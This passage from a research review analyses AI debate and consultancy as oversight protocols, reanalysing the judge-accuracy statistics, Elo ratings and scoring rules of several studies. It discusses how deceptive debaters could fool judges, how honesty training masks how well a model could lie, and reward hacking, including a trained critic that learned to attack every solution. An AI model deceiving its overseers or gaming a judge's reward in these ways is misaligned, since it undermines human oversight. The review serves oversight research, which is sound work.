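| Technology, debate before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 7 of 66 (11%) | 21 of 61 (34%) |
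| Technology, debate before discussion with models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 14 of 53 (26%) | 18 of 52 (35%) |
| Technology, consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

In the COVID-19 consultancies, 164 of 448 verdicts changed, while average accuracy moved by little more than a point. The table also shows that, in both studies, consultancy corrected at least as large a share of the mistaken judges as debate did. Debate did better because it led far fewer judges to abandon a correct answer. That fits the idea that an opponent protects the judge from a persuasive false case, which is a more modest achievement than correcting mistaken judges.

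### Testing the 16-point rise

The debate group began 10 points below the consultancy group, which complicates the comparison. Two reasonable measures give different answers.

- Final accuracy was 8.9 points higher with debate, with a 95% confidence interval from about −6 to +24.
- The change in accuracy was 18.8 points better with debate, with an interval from about 2 to 36.

These two figures differ because of the starting gap. Comparing changes favors debate because its judges started lower, which is fair only if the low start reflects something real about those judges.

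The debate group's low initial accuracy was probably bad luck, at least in part. Among people with an incorrect general belief, only 20% of the debate group first chose the right specific statement, compared with 33% in the other four conditions combined. A group that scores unusually low by chance tends to do better when asked again, whatever happens in between. This is regression toward the mean, and when most people are guessing on a two-option question, the mean is close to 50%. If all 92 judges had ignored the debate and guessed afresh, their accuracy would have risen from 41% to about 50%. Their actual accuracy after the debate, 57.6%, is not clearly better than guessing (p ≈ 0.18).

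Regression toward chance doesn't explain the whole rise. If judges had simply guessed again, they would have abandoned about half of their correct answers, but they abandoned only 4 of 38. The two discussion groups also improved after the debate, although they started close to 50% and so had little room to regress toward chance. Across all three debate groups, the accuracy of the 324 judges rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly above chance, so ten points is a better estimate of the rise than sixteen.

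Whether debate beats consultancy is less certain on these data. The pooled debate judges finished 10 points above the consultancy judges, but the interval is wide, from about −2 to +22, mainly because only 80 people saw a consultancy. Detecting a nine-point difference reliably would take about 500 judges per condition. The groups also differed in smaller ways. The correct general belief was held by 60% of consultancy judges and 51% of debate judges, and the two groups earned different hourly rates. The team also excluded people who failed an attention check after reading the transcript, which may have filtered out different kinds of people in each group.

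Neither this study nor the COVID-19 one included judges who answered twice with nothing to read in between. Such a group would measure regression directly, along with any effect of having already answered once.

Carro and colleagues also grouped judges who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The groups reuse judges from the debate conditions, so this is not independent evidence for debate. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

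### Model judges that knew the answers

Carro and colleagues also used eight language models as judges of their debates. The models started with much higher accuracy than people did, probably because the facts were in their training data.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
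| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.40% | 62.80% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.30% | 47.50% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.20% | 58.60% |

Only GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant after correction. Claude Sonnet 4's drop was borderline (p = 0.068), and its accuracy also fell after a consultancy, from 84.38% to 76.56%.

High starting scores make some of these gains look smaller than they are. GPT-5.2 went from 30 errors to 19 in 198 judgments, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 14 to 8. Gemini 3 Flash's errors fell by a larger share (43% against 37%), but its gain was only 3 points and wasn't statistically significant. Experimenters comparing judges with different amounts of knowledge should report the share of errors removed as well as the points gained, although that share is uncertain with only 14 errors.

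One possible cause of the losses is that the small open models favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side went first and 42.4% when it went second. The prompts may also have lowered accuracy. The team's final-verdict prompt instructs a single judge to consider the belief it stated earlier and not to rely on general knowledge. The prompt before the debate contains neither instruction. If judges with no assigned belief received the same final prompt, a model that obeyed it would have set aside the knowledge that made it 85% accurate.

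The team put a correct or incorrect general belief into each model's instructions so that some judges would start out wrong. This lowered average starting accuracy to about 50%, but an apparent null result could then contain two large opposite effects. GPT-5.2's average accuracy went from 51.5% to 52.5% after the debate, while accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% for judges with the correct belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for those with the incorrect belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2% for its judges with the incorrect belief.

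Assigning a judge model a false belief is a poor substitute for a person's real mistake. GPT-5.2 could already answer most of the questions correctly but was told to argue from a false premise, and Carro and colleagues concede that judges may have treated staying in that role as conflicting with revising the belief. A judge that keeps the false belief may therefore simply be following its instructions.

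## The consultancy baseline and who chooses the answer

One common baseline is the judge answering alone, and its score depends on what it already knows. The other is consultancy, where results depend on whether the experimenters assign the consultant an answer or let it choose one.

### A worst case of training on human feedback

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy to measure what the opponent adds to a debate. Without the opponent, the judge is much like an RLHF rater. RLHF may teach a model to mislead as a side effect, for example by telling raters what they want to hear. Consultancy makes the dishonesty explicit by requiring the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. They call this a worst-case variant of RLHF and concede that a real model would probably be right more than half the time. They chose an even split because a debate also starts with two answers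 that are equally likely to be correct.

They doubled the consultant's limits to 1,500 characters, of which 500 could be quotation, so that each round had as much text as a debate round. The scores in the last column use the same rule as the debates, including the penalty for extra rounds.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 |
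| People, consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4, debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4, consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 |

A judge who gave each answer a 50% chance and stopped immediately would score −1. On average, people who questioned a human consultant for four rounds scored lower than that.

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy has a fragile p-value of 0.04. The percentages fit 130 correct verdicts out of 154 for debate and 71 out of 96 for consultancy. With one more wrong verdict in debate, the same test would give about 0.06.

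The consultancy sessions also started later than the debates. Michael and colleagues collected sessions from February to August 2023, but they developed the consultancy baseline only in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the set of participants changed over those months. The late start could have biased the gap between debate and consultancy in either direction. By June, participants had judged many debates and no consultancies, which may have lowered their consultancy scores, but months of general practice may have raised them.

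An appendix to the study contains two partial checks. The first compared how much judges' correctness varied within a single story or question with how much it varied overall. The figures were similar, so a few unusually hard stories probably don't explain the gap. The second fitted a statistical model that gave each judge a separate level of skill. Human consultancy still came out worse than human debate (p = 0.0487), with a typical judge correct about 75% of the time in consultancy and 86% in debate. The model doesn't account for who argued or when. The gap is probably real, since Khan and colleagues later found the same ten-point gap when people judged GPT-4-Turbo, but this experiment would be weak evidence on its own.

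The result also depends on how well the consultants lie. Human consultants defending the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 did so much less often. Judges were right in 87% of the sessions where it defended the wrong answer, but in only 74% of those where it defended the correct one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could settle the question by catching GPT-4 in a clumsy lie, but kept some doubt when it was honest. A consultant that lies badly makes consultancy look like a good protocol and leaves debate little room to improve on it.

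### What the coin toss does to the score

Let $a$ be the share of correct consultants that the judge believes, $b$ the share of incorrect ones it believes, and $c$ the share of questions on which a consultant free to choose would pick the correct answer. Judge accuracy under the two arrangements is

$$A_{\text{assigned}} = \tfrac{1}{2}a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b), \qquad A_{\text{open}} = c\,a + (1-c)(1-b)$$

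A judge who always believes the consultant has $a = b = 1$. This judge scores 50% when the experimenters assign the answers and exactly $c$ when the consultant chooses. If the consultant chooses the right answer 88% of the time, the judge also scores 88% without evaluating any arguments. That score measures what the strong model knows and how willing it is to say so.

A careful judge can even do worse than a credulous one. The people who judged human consultancies believed 40% of the incorrect consultants and, if the assignments split evenly, about 88% of the correct ones. Suppose the same judges met consultants who chose their own answers and were right 88% of the time. They would score about 85%, three points less than someone who never read the arguments. With these judges, scepticism pays only if the consultants are right less than about 83% of the time. (This assumes that freely chosen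 wrong answers are as easy to catch as assigned ones, which is doubtful.)

Assigned consultancy is a weak baseline because in half of the sessions nobody defends the correct answer, whereas in a debate somebody always does. A win for debate over this baseline shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time, but not that debate beats asking the strong model and believing its answer.

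The assigned version has an advantage as a measurement, though, because its score depends only on how well the judge tells correct consultants from incorrect ones. The formula rearranges to $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b)$, so a consultant's knowledge doesn't raise the score by itself. Assigning answers also gives experimenters plenty of wrong answers to study.

### Letting the consultant choose

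Fabien Roger proposed open consultancy in a 2024 post on the LessWrong forum. As Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) summarise the proposal in *Confirmation bias*, a strong model that the developers don't trust picks a side of a two-option question and justifies it. An evaluator then estimates the probability that this side is correct, and the developers use that estimate as the model's training reward. Roger considers the training essential to a strong baseline because it teaches the consultant to be convincing.

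Kenton and colleagues tested a version without the training, using transcripts they already had from running two consultancies on each question, one for each answer. They asked Gemini Pro 1.5, their consultant, to answer each question directly, giving it the article on the hidden-text tasks, and kept the consultancy in which it had been assigned the answer it chose.

They built open debate in the same way. The debater whose assigned answer matched the model's own choice became the "protagonist" and the other the "antagonist". Every debate already had a debater for each answer, so the relabelling changes no verdicts, but it lets the team measure how often the judge sides with the answer the model would have given, and whether the judge notices when that answer is wrong.

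The model chose the correct answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of the questions with images. Judges sided with the model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate on every type of task. On the hidden-text tasks, they were also more accurate in open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge was about equally accurate under both protocols, and the weaker judges were more accurate in open consultancy.

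Open consultancy was more accurate than open debate, whereas debate beat consultancy on both groups of text tasks when roles were assigned. This was mainly because judges in open consultancy followed a consultant who was usually right. They were about as convinced by the consultant's wrong choices as by its correct ones. In open debate, judges caught far more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the correct ones.

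With invented figures, suppose judges are right 95% of the time when an open consultant chooses correctly and 10% when it doesn't, and that the corresponding figures for open debate are 85% and 50%. If the model chooses correctly on 88% of questions, then

$$A_{\text{consultancy}} = 0.88 \times 0.95 + 0.12 \times 0.10 \approx 85\%, \qquad A_{\text{debate}} = 0.88 \times 0.85 + 0.12 \times 0.50 \approx 81\%$$

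Consultancy is four points more accurate than debate, but debate catches five times as many of the model's mistakes. Which matters more depends on how the verdicts are used. Someone who wants answers now is better off with consultancy's 85% accuracy. A developer who trains on the verdicts has more reason to worry about missed mistakes, since under open consultancy the model is rewarded for nearly every mistake it makes. Kenton and colleagues make this argument about training, but a judge who rejects many correct answers also trains the model badly.

 

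There are also few wrong choices. At 128 questions per task, the model's percentages work out to about 46 wrong choices on the hidden-text tasks, 102 on the other text tasks and 37 on the image task.

Those questions are unlikely to be typical. Judges did about equally well whether consultants chose the correct answer or were assigned it, but they did worse when consultants chose the wrong answer than when they were assigned it. Kenton and colleagues suggest a selection effect. A strong model picks the wrong answer mostly on hard questions, while experimenters also assign wrong answers on easy questions, where the judge can often spot the flawed argument. Alternatively, a model may argue better for an answer it believes. The filter selects for both hard questions and believed answers, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Checking the judge's accuracy alone on the same questions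 would help, at least where no information was hidden from the judge.

An experiment that assigns the model its answers overstates how well a judge would catch the model's real errors.

### Two consultants and no reply

In a debate, unlike in a consultancy, the judge hears a case for each answer and the two sides respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses three kinds of consultancy to separate these two differences.

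- In single consultancy, one consultant gives two speeches for an assigned answer. The judge asks no questions.
- In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultancy for each answer separately, and the experimenters average the two verdicts.
- In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultancies together and gives one verdict. Neither consultant sees what the other wrote.

Averaging the verdicts from both consultancies helps when the judge is too trusting. For example, it might give answer A an 80% chance after reading the case for A, and answer B a 70% chance after reading the case for B. These verdicts contradict each other, because the second implies only a 30% chance for A. The average for A is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, so the answer with the slightly better case wins, and the judge's bias toward whichever answer is being argued for cancels out.

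Judges had been too quick to trust consultants. Before the team trained it, GPT-4-Turbo sided with the consultant 72% of the time, and the team notes that the judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. When half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer, a judge that agrees 90% of the time can't be right more than 60% of the time. So the team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to make the baseline tougher. The debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model that could read the stories.

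The team tested them on 433 QuALITY questions and averaged the results over several stages of the models' training. They also let an early version of the debater choose which answer to defend. They called a question easy if it chose correctly, which happened 66% of the time.

| What the judge read | All questions | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
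| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate appear before the debaters reply to each other. Four come from having a case for each answer, and three more from reading the cases side by side. The exchange between debaters adds almost nothing on easy questions. On hard ones it seems to add nearly four points, but the exchange is not the only difference between the conditions, so it may not account for the whole gain.

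The remaining two-point gap in judge accuracy between debate and double consultancy doesn't isolate the effect of refutation, because the models were trained differently. The debaters had learned to win debates, while double consultancy reused models that had learned to win single consultancies. The team also ran a one-speech version, in which debate and double consultancy are the same procedure for the judge. Judges were equally accurate with both at the start of training, but by the second half they did better with the models trained for debate. The two points may therefore come from what the debaters learned in training, and the team found little evidence that refutation affected the verdicts.

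The hard questions also allow a comparison with open consultancy. A judge who simply accepted the small model's own choice would be right 66% of the time, well below the 77% for debate. Debate therefore beats deference here, partly because this judge is a far more capable model than the debaters and lacks only the story. (The team warns that it trained the small model to defend answers and not to pick them, so 66% may understate what it knows.)

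Double consultancy also matches debate in the number of speeches the judge reads, and Elasky and colleagues later used it to check whether extra computation explains debate's gains.

### Scoring the model's incentive

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) argues that judge accuracy is the wrong measure altogether. Its main example is OpenTrust, a protocol in which the model picks its answer and the judge always believes it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was allowed to choose its answers to a sample of grade-school mathematics questions, it was right more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat most protocols on judge accuracy, although it involves no oversight.

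They would rather measure how much a protocol rewards the model for telling the truth. The experimenters run the protocol twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the correct answer and once for the wrong one, and compare how far the judge believes it. The agent score difference is

$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

Here $p_{\top}$ is the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer after the model has argued for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability it assigns to the wrong answer after the model has argued for that. The two come from separate runs, so they needn't add up to one. If $p_{\top}$ is 0.8 and $p_{\bot}$ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29. In a debate where identical debaters speak simultaneously, swapping their roles leaves the transcript unchanged, so the two probabilities do add up to one.

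The table applies the measure to five invented judges. The last two columns give each judge's average probability for the correct answer, first when the experimenters assign answers evenly and then when the model chooses its own and is right 88% of the time.

| Invented case | $p_{\top}$ | $p_{\bot}$ | ASD | Answers assigned | Model chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, guessing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
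| Judge believes every consultant | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| Trusting judge, consultancy | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.29 | 60% | 75% |
| Suspicious judge, consultancy | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.10 | 60% | 37% |
| Debate | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.39 | 80% | 80% |

The measure works as intended in the second row, where a judge that trusts blindly scores zero despite its 88%. In the fourth row, the suspicious judge believes almost nobody but scores nearly four times as high as the trusting judge, even though both separate truth from falsehood by 20 points. The gap arises because logarithms magnify differences between small probabilities.

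For their own experiments, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replace the logarithm with the Brier score, which is based on squared errors and avoids infinite values. As they write the formula, it simplifies to

$$\text{ASD}_{\text{Brier}} = 2\,(p_{\top} - p_{\bot})$$

$\text{ASD}_{\text{Brier}}$ is a rescaling of the "answers assigned" column. If $\bar{p}$ is the judge's average probability on the correct answer under an even assignment, then $\text{ASD}_{\text{Brier}} = 4\bar{p} - 2$ for debate, for consultancy and for the judge alone. It therefore ranks protocols exactly as the old 50/50 design does, provided that experimenters average probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The argument against using judge accuracy is good for open consultancy but much weaker for assigned consultancy.

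The same conversion makes their results easier to interpret. They used 100 grade-school math questions, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the agents.

| Protocol | ASD (Brier) | Equivalent average probability on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 81% |
| One argument for one answer | 1.229 | 81% |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.283 to 0.367 | 57% to 59% |
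| Debate, four versions | 1.366 to 1.423 | 84% to 86% |

Debate scores more than 25 points above consultancy but only three to five points above the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. Comparing debate only with consultancy would therefore overstate how much debate adds.

The judge did worse with consultancy than with no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues attribute this to the conversation between judge and consultant, since a single argument without conversation did not have this effect. They may be right, but the consultants also had a different prompt, which told them that their sole goal was to convince the judge, while the agents who gave a single argument had the debaters' prompt. The team describes the experiment as small and demonstrative. The measure also relies on models lying about as well when instructed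 to as a dishonest model would by choice.

### People who know the model is usually right

Recchia and colleagues tested open consultancy on human judges to see how people respond to a model's real answer when they know it is "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". People tend to favour evidence for what they already believe (confirmation bias), and may believe a machine because it is a machine. Experiments with an assigned consultant can't measure how much these tendencies matter, because judges have no reason to expect the consultant to be right.

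The team reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' chat experiment. On the multiple-choice exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The pattern suggests a simple strategy of answering the questions they knew and copying the model on the rest. People using this strategy would outscore both unaided people and the model alone, even if they couldn't spot the model's mistakes. Their advantage would shrink as models came to know everything the participants did.

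The first study used questions that most people can't answer, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Each of 192 online participants answered four two-option questions and gave a probability, chatted with an OpenAI model from 2023, and answered again. The model's own answer was correct on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants went straight to the chat, the open consultancy condition. The other half first read the model's arguments for both answers, much as in a double consultancy.

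Participants' accuracy rose from about 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but the model alone scored 75%, significantly more (p = 0.007), so they would have done better by copying its answers.

Reading both arguments affected how people used the model more than how often they were right. People who went straight to the chat multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about five, and those who had read both arguments by about three. Final accuracy was 69% without the arguments and 73% with them, and the arguments had no significant effect on the improvement (p = 0.43). In an exploratory analysis, people who had read both arguments were more accurate when the model was wrong (p < 0.001). Kenton and colleagues' model judges showed a similar pattern in open debate, where they caught more errors and trusted the correct answers less.

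Across both groups, 72 participants (37.5%) correctly answered the one question the model had got wrong, though not all through skill. In 20 of their conversations the model happened to support the correct answer, and 12 others involved slips, prior knowledge, outside help or no useful information. In the remaining 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways.

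The overall figures imply that participants were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. From this and the 37.5%, we can calculate how the same people would have scored under each baseline.

| Baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Consultant assigned the correct answer half the time | about 60% |
| Open consultancy, as in the study | 71% |
| Believing the model every time | 75% |

A protocol that brought these judges to 70% would therefore seem to succeed by ten points against the first baseline and fail by five against the last. If anything, the 60% probably makes assigned consultancy look more realistic than it is, because the errors behind that figure come from questions the model really found hard.

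In a second study, the team gave participants long answers from GPT-4 and let them check the claims online. One group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to do the research, but did no better overall. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones.

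## Stronger debaters, by sampling and by training

A judge's accuracy after a debate or a consultancy depends partly on how well the models argue. Experimenters can make a model argue better without changing the protocol, by sampling many drafts and keeping the best or by training the model to win. If they do this for the debaters but not for the consultant, part of debate's lead comes from the stronger model. Future supervisors will face stronger arguers than today's models, so they also need to know whether a protocol becomes more or less accurate as models argue better.

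### Win rates and Elo ratings

Khan and colleagues measure a debater's strength by how often a judge sides with it, whether or not it is right. Suppose debater $D_1$ defends answer $a_1$ and debater $D_2$ defends answer $a_2$ on each of $N$ questions. If the judge picks $D_1$'s answer on $W_1$ of them, the win rate of $D_1$ is

$$\omega_1 = \frac{W_1}{N}$$

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the team runs each match twice, swapping sides, and averages the two results. If the average $\bar{\omega}_1$ is above one half, $D_1$ is the more persuasive debater.

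A win rate of 60% means little unless we know who the opponent was. Khan and colleagues therefore convert win rates into Elo ratings, a system from chess, by finding the ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$ that best fit

$$\bar{\omega}_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

Debaters with equal ratings each win half of their matches. A 100-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 64%, and a 200-point lead to 76%.

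Neither measure needs an answer key. A developer could therefore raise a debater's rating on questions nobody can answer, and hope that the judge's accuracy rises with it. To test this hope on questions with known answers, Khan and colleagues give each model two ratings, $E^C$ when it defends the correct answer and $E^I$ when it defends the incorrect one. When two copies of a model debate each other, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so their formula gives

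$$A_{\text{debate}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E^C - E^I)/400}}$$

If training adds 150 points to both a model's rating for defending the truth and its rating for defending falsehoods, the judge's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy rises only when the model improves more at defending the truth than at defending falsehoods.

In a consultancy there is no opponent, so nothing cancels. Let $w$ be the share of sessions in which the judge sides with the consultant, when half of the consultants defend the wrong answer. Even if the judge believes every correct consultant, the rest of the wins must come from incorrect ones, and for $w$ of at least one half

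$$A_{\text{consultancy}} \le \tfrac{3}{2} - w$$

A consultant who wins 70% of the time therefore limits the judge to 80% accuracy.

These formulas show why a debate between strong models shouldn't be compared with a consultancy run on a weaker model. The figures below are invented, but they follow the trend that Khan and colleagues report.

| Invented model | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead |
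|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 66% | 60% | 6 points |
| Stronger | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

A laboratory that uses the stronger model for debate and the weaker one for consultancy measures a 16-point lead for debate, which is not the correct lead for either model. In this example, the mismatch understates debate's lead at the higher strength. With open consultancy, the error could go the other way, because a stronger consultant usually knows more answers and using a weaker one would make the baseline too easy to beat. The laboratory can't tell the direction of its error until it has also run debate with the weaker model and consultancy with the stronger one.

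In their main comparison, Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 sampling for both debaters and consultants.

### What sampling did to the judge

For best-of-N sampling, a second copy of GPT-4-Turbo picked the draft most likely to convince a judge. Like the judge, this copy could not see the story. The team also tried critique-and-refinement, in which a model writes several criticisms of a draft, the selecting model picks the most helpful one, and the debater rewrites its argument.

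They applied these methods in varying amounts to four language models, producing 20 debaters. Each debater played four matches in a Swiss-style tournament, which avoids playing every possible pairing. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness most, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most persuasive. Best-of-N helped more than critique-and-refinement at an equal number of model calls. Its benefit levelled off at around 16 drafts, though they also made sampling more random for the best-of-32 run, which may have hurt that run's results.

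Each model then debated a copy of itself on a separate set of questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, and the advantage of defending the correct answer also grew with the rating. In consultancy, judges' accuracy fell as the consultants became more persuasive.

Khan and colleagues suggest that human feedback had already taught these models to argue well for correct answers and badly for incorrect ones, so optimisation had more room to improve the dishonest side. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the same optimisation favoured the honest side in debate. A simpler account is that judges already believed most of the correct consultants, so only the incorrect ones had much room to improve. Debaters face no such limit, because one side's gain is the other's loss. The inequality above also means that accuracy must fall once a consultant wins most of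 the time. The team fitted the lines in its consultancy chart with an added point of 50% accuracy at a 100% win rate, which is true by definition rather than observed.

GPT-4-Turbo both selected the drafts and judged the debates, so the debate trend might only reflect higher-rated debaters producing arguments it rated highly. However, accuracy still rose with debater strength when the matches were rerun with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

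A second worry, which is harder to dismiss, is that the stronger debaters also quoted more. Within each model family, debaters that used best-of-N or critique-and-refinement included more verified quotes, and stronger debaters preferred longer ones. GPT-4-Turbo rarely invented quotations, while weaker models did so more often. A judge who cannot see the story gets more of it from a strong debater, so better retrieval probably explains some of the rise in accuracy. Length can also distort the ratings. In an early test, debaters told to write longer arguments earned higher Elo ratings, so the team rejected any argument outside a range of 70 to 150 words.

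### Weaker trends elsewhere

In a 2023 progress update on Anthropic's debate research, Ansh Radhakrishnan described an early attempt to strengthen debaters by reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward. The debaters were versions of Claude 2, arguing about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, with a quote checker. Each wrote a single opening statement without seeing its opponent's.

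Each debater's reward was the judge's raw score for its answer letter minus the score for the other letter. If the judge scored A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the debater defending A earned 1.5 and the other lost 1.5. Training raised the debaters' Elo ratings, and best-of-N sampling raised them further. But judge accuracy was not strongly related to debater rating. Radhakrishnan thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show a strong relationship.

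Judge accuracy did rise in this experiment, but because the team also trained the judge on debates with known answers. They trained a "blind" judge as well, which saw only the question and the two options.

| Judge's training step | Judge reading a debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each figure for the judge reading a debate averages over debaters of every strength, so the rise from 73% to 78% comes from a better judge. A reader who saw only the first and last rows could easily attribute the rise to the debaters.

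Several differences between the two experiments might explain the flat result. Radhakrishnan's debaters all came from one model, while Khan and colleagues compared four and found that the choice of model mattered most. The blind judge was already right 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which left less room for better arguments to improve accuracy. Radhakrishnan, whose models trained on 1,586 questions, considered the shortage of tasks and data the biggest obstacle to larger gains.

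The difference I would bet on is the quotes.

The amount of quoted text stayed roughly constant during Radhakrishnan's training, and accuracy stayed flat. In the other experiment, the stronger debaters quoted more, and accuracy rose. These results fit the idea that stronger debaters help the judge mainly by quoting more of the story, but the experiments differ in too many ways to prove it.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than earlier studies had reported. In six of their nine tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so a debater who was better at finding quotes had little to add. This fits the same explanation but, again, doesn't prove it.

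### Debaters that lie badly

Developers train most language models to be honest, and this training affects debate scores. One debater must defend the wrong answer, and the models that Khan and colleagues used often conceded instead, though they rarely did so on QuALITY.

In the Elo formula, a reluctant liar has a low $E^I$, which widens the gap $E^C - E^I$ and raises judge accuracy. The gap therefore mixes two things. One is the real advantage of defending the truth, which debate relies on. The other is the model's unwillingness or inability to lie, which a deceptive model would not share. Suppose a debater has a 200-point advantage when it defends the correct answer, which gives the judge 76% accuracy, and that 120 of those points come from honesty training. A debater without that handicap would have an advantage of only 80 points, and the judge's accuracy would fall to 61%. (The 120 is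 invented, and nobody has measured the real figure.)

In the consultancies that Michael and colleagues ran, skilled people defending the wrong answer deceived the judge about three times as often as GPT-4 did. Catching GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence that the same judge would catch a capable liar.

Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilled debaters make judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. When people argued instead of GPT-4, judges were six percentage points more accurate in debate and six points less accurate in consultancy. Each difference is about one standard error, so the percentages alone are weak evidence. Their analysis of the judges' mistakes supports the conclusion, as does the trend that Khan and colleagues found later. But people and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides their skill at lying, so the differences in accuracy may not be due to skill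 alone.

Best-of-N sampling doesn't remove the problem, because it selects among drafts the model already tends to write. If honesty training has made good lies very rare, sixteen drafts may not include one. Further training can make rare behaviour common. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of sampling and say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

### The verdict and the model's own answer

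Experimenters should also measure success differently when they use debate for training. The verdict is then only a training signal, so they should check whether the trained model gives better answers, rather than whether the verdict is right, as they would if the debate were used to answer a question.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* was the first study to show that training debaters makes judges more accurate. Radhakrishnan's earlier attempt had found no significant increase. The debaters and consultants shared a starting model, a judge and a set of questions, but trained on different games. The experimenters assigned each debater its answer, which was wrong half the time, so the training did not reward the model for choosing answers well.

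Later experiments let the model write its own solution. In a smaller one from 2026, Qwen3-30B played both a proposer that solved a competition mathematics problem and a critic that attacked the solution. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept the solution, and its decision set the rewards. The experimenters compared this with two runs without a critic, one with rewards from the same judge and one with rewards from the answer key, which should give an upper limit on performance.

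The proposer's accuracy on held-out problems rose in every run. With the weak judge, the debate runs finished between the run without a critic and the ceiling. With a judge as strong as the debaters, all runs finished close together, which makes sense because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start.

Meanwhile, the weak judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emphatic language, and in longer debates it would first agree that a solution was correct and then condemn it in the final turn. The proposer kept improving because training rewards a proposal for doing better than the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the judge needs only a slight preference for correct solutions. For example, a judge that accepts 10% of correct solutions and 2% of incorrect ones rejects most correct solutions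 but still gives them more reward on average.

The runs used the same starting model, judge and problems, but different amounts of computation. Including private reasoning, a long debate generates six pieces of text per problem, while a proposer working alone generates two. The experimenters also put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, and they used only one random seed. The result is encouraging, but I wouldn't trust its size.

 

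### Debate training against AI feedback

The more careful test, from Google DeepMind, is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026). It starts from standard reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one language model judges another's answers and its judgments become the reward. This method is vulnerable to reward hacking, in which the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

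The model under training was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. In the baseline, a player called Alice solves a mathematics problem and the judge decides eight times whether her final answer is correct. Her reward $r$ is the share of votes in her favour. In debate, a second player called Bob reads her solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes, and he earns $1 - r$. The same model plays both roles and learns from both. A third run based its rewards on the answer key.

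| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads Alice's solution and Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

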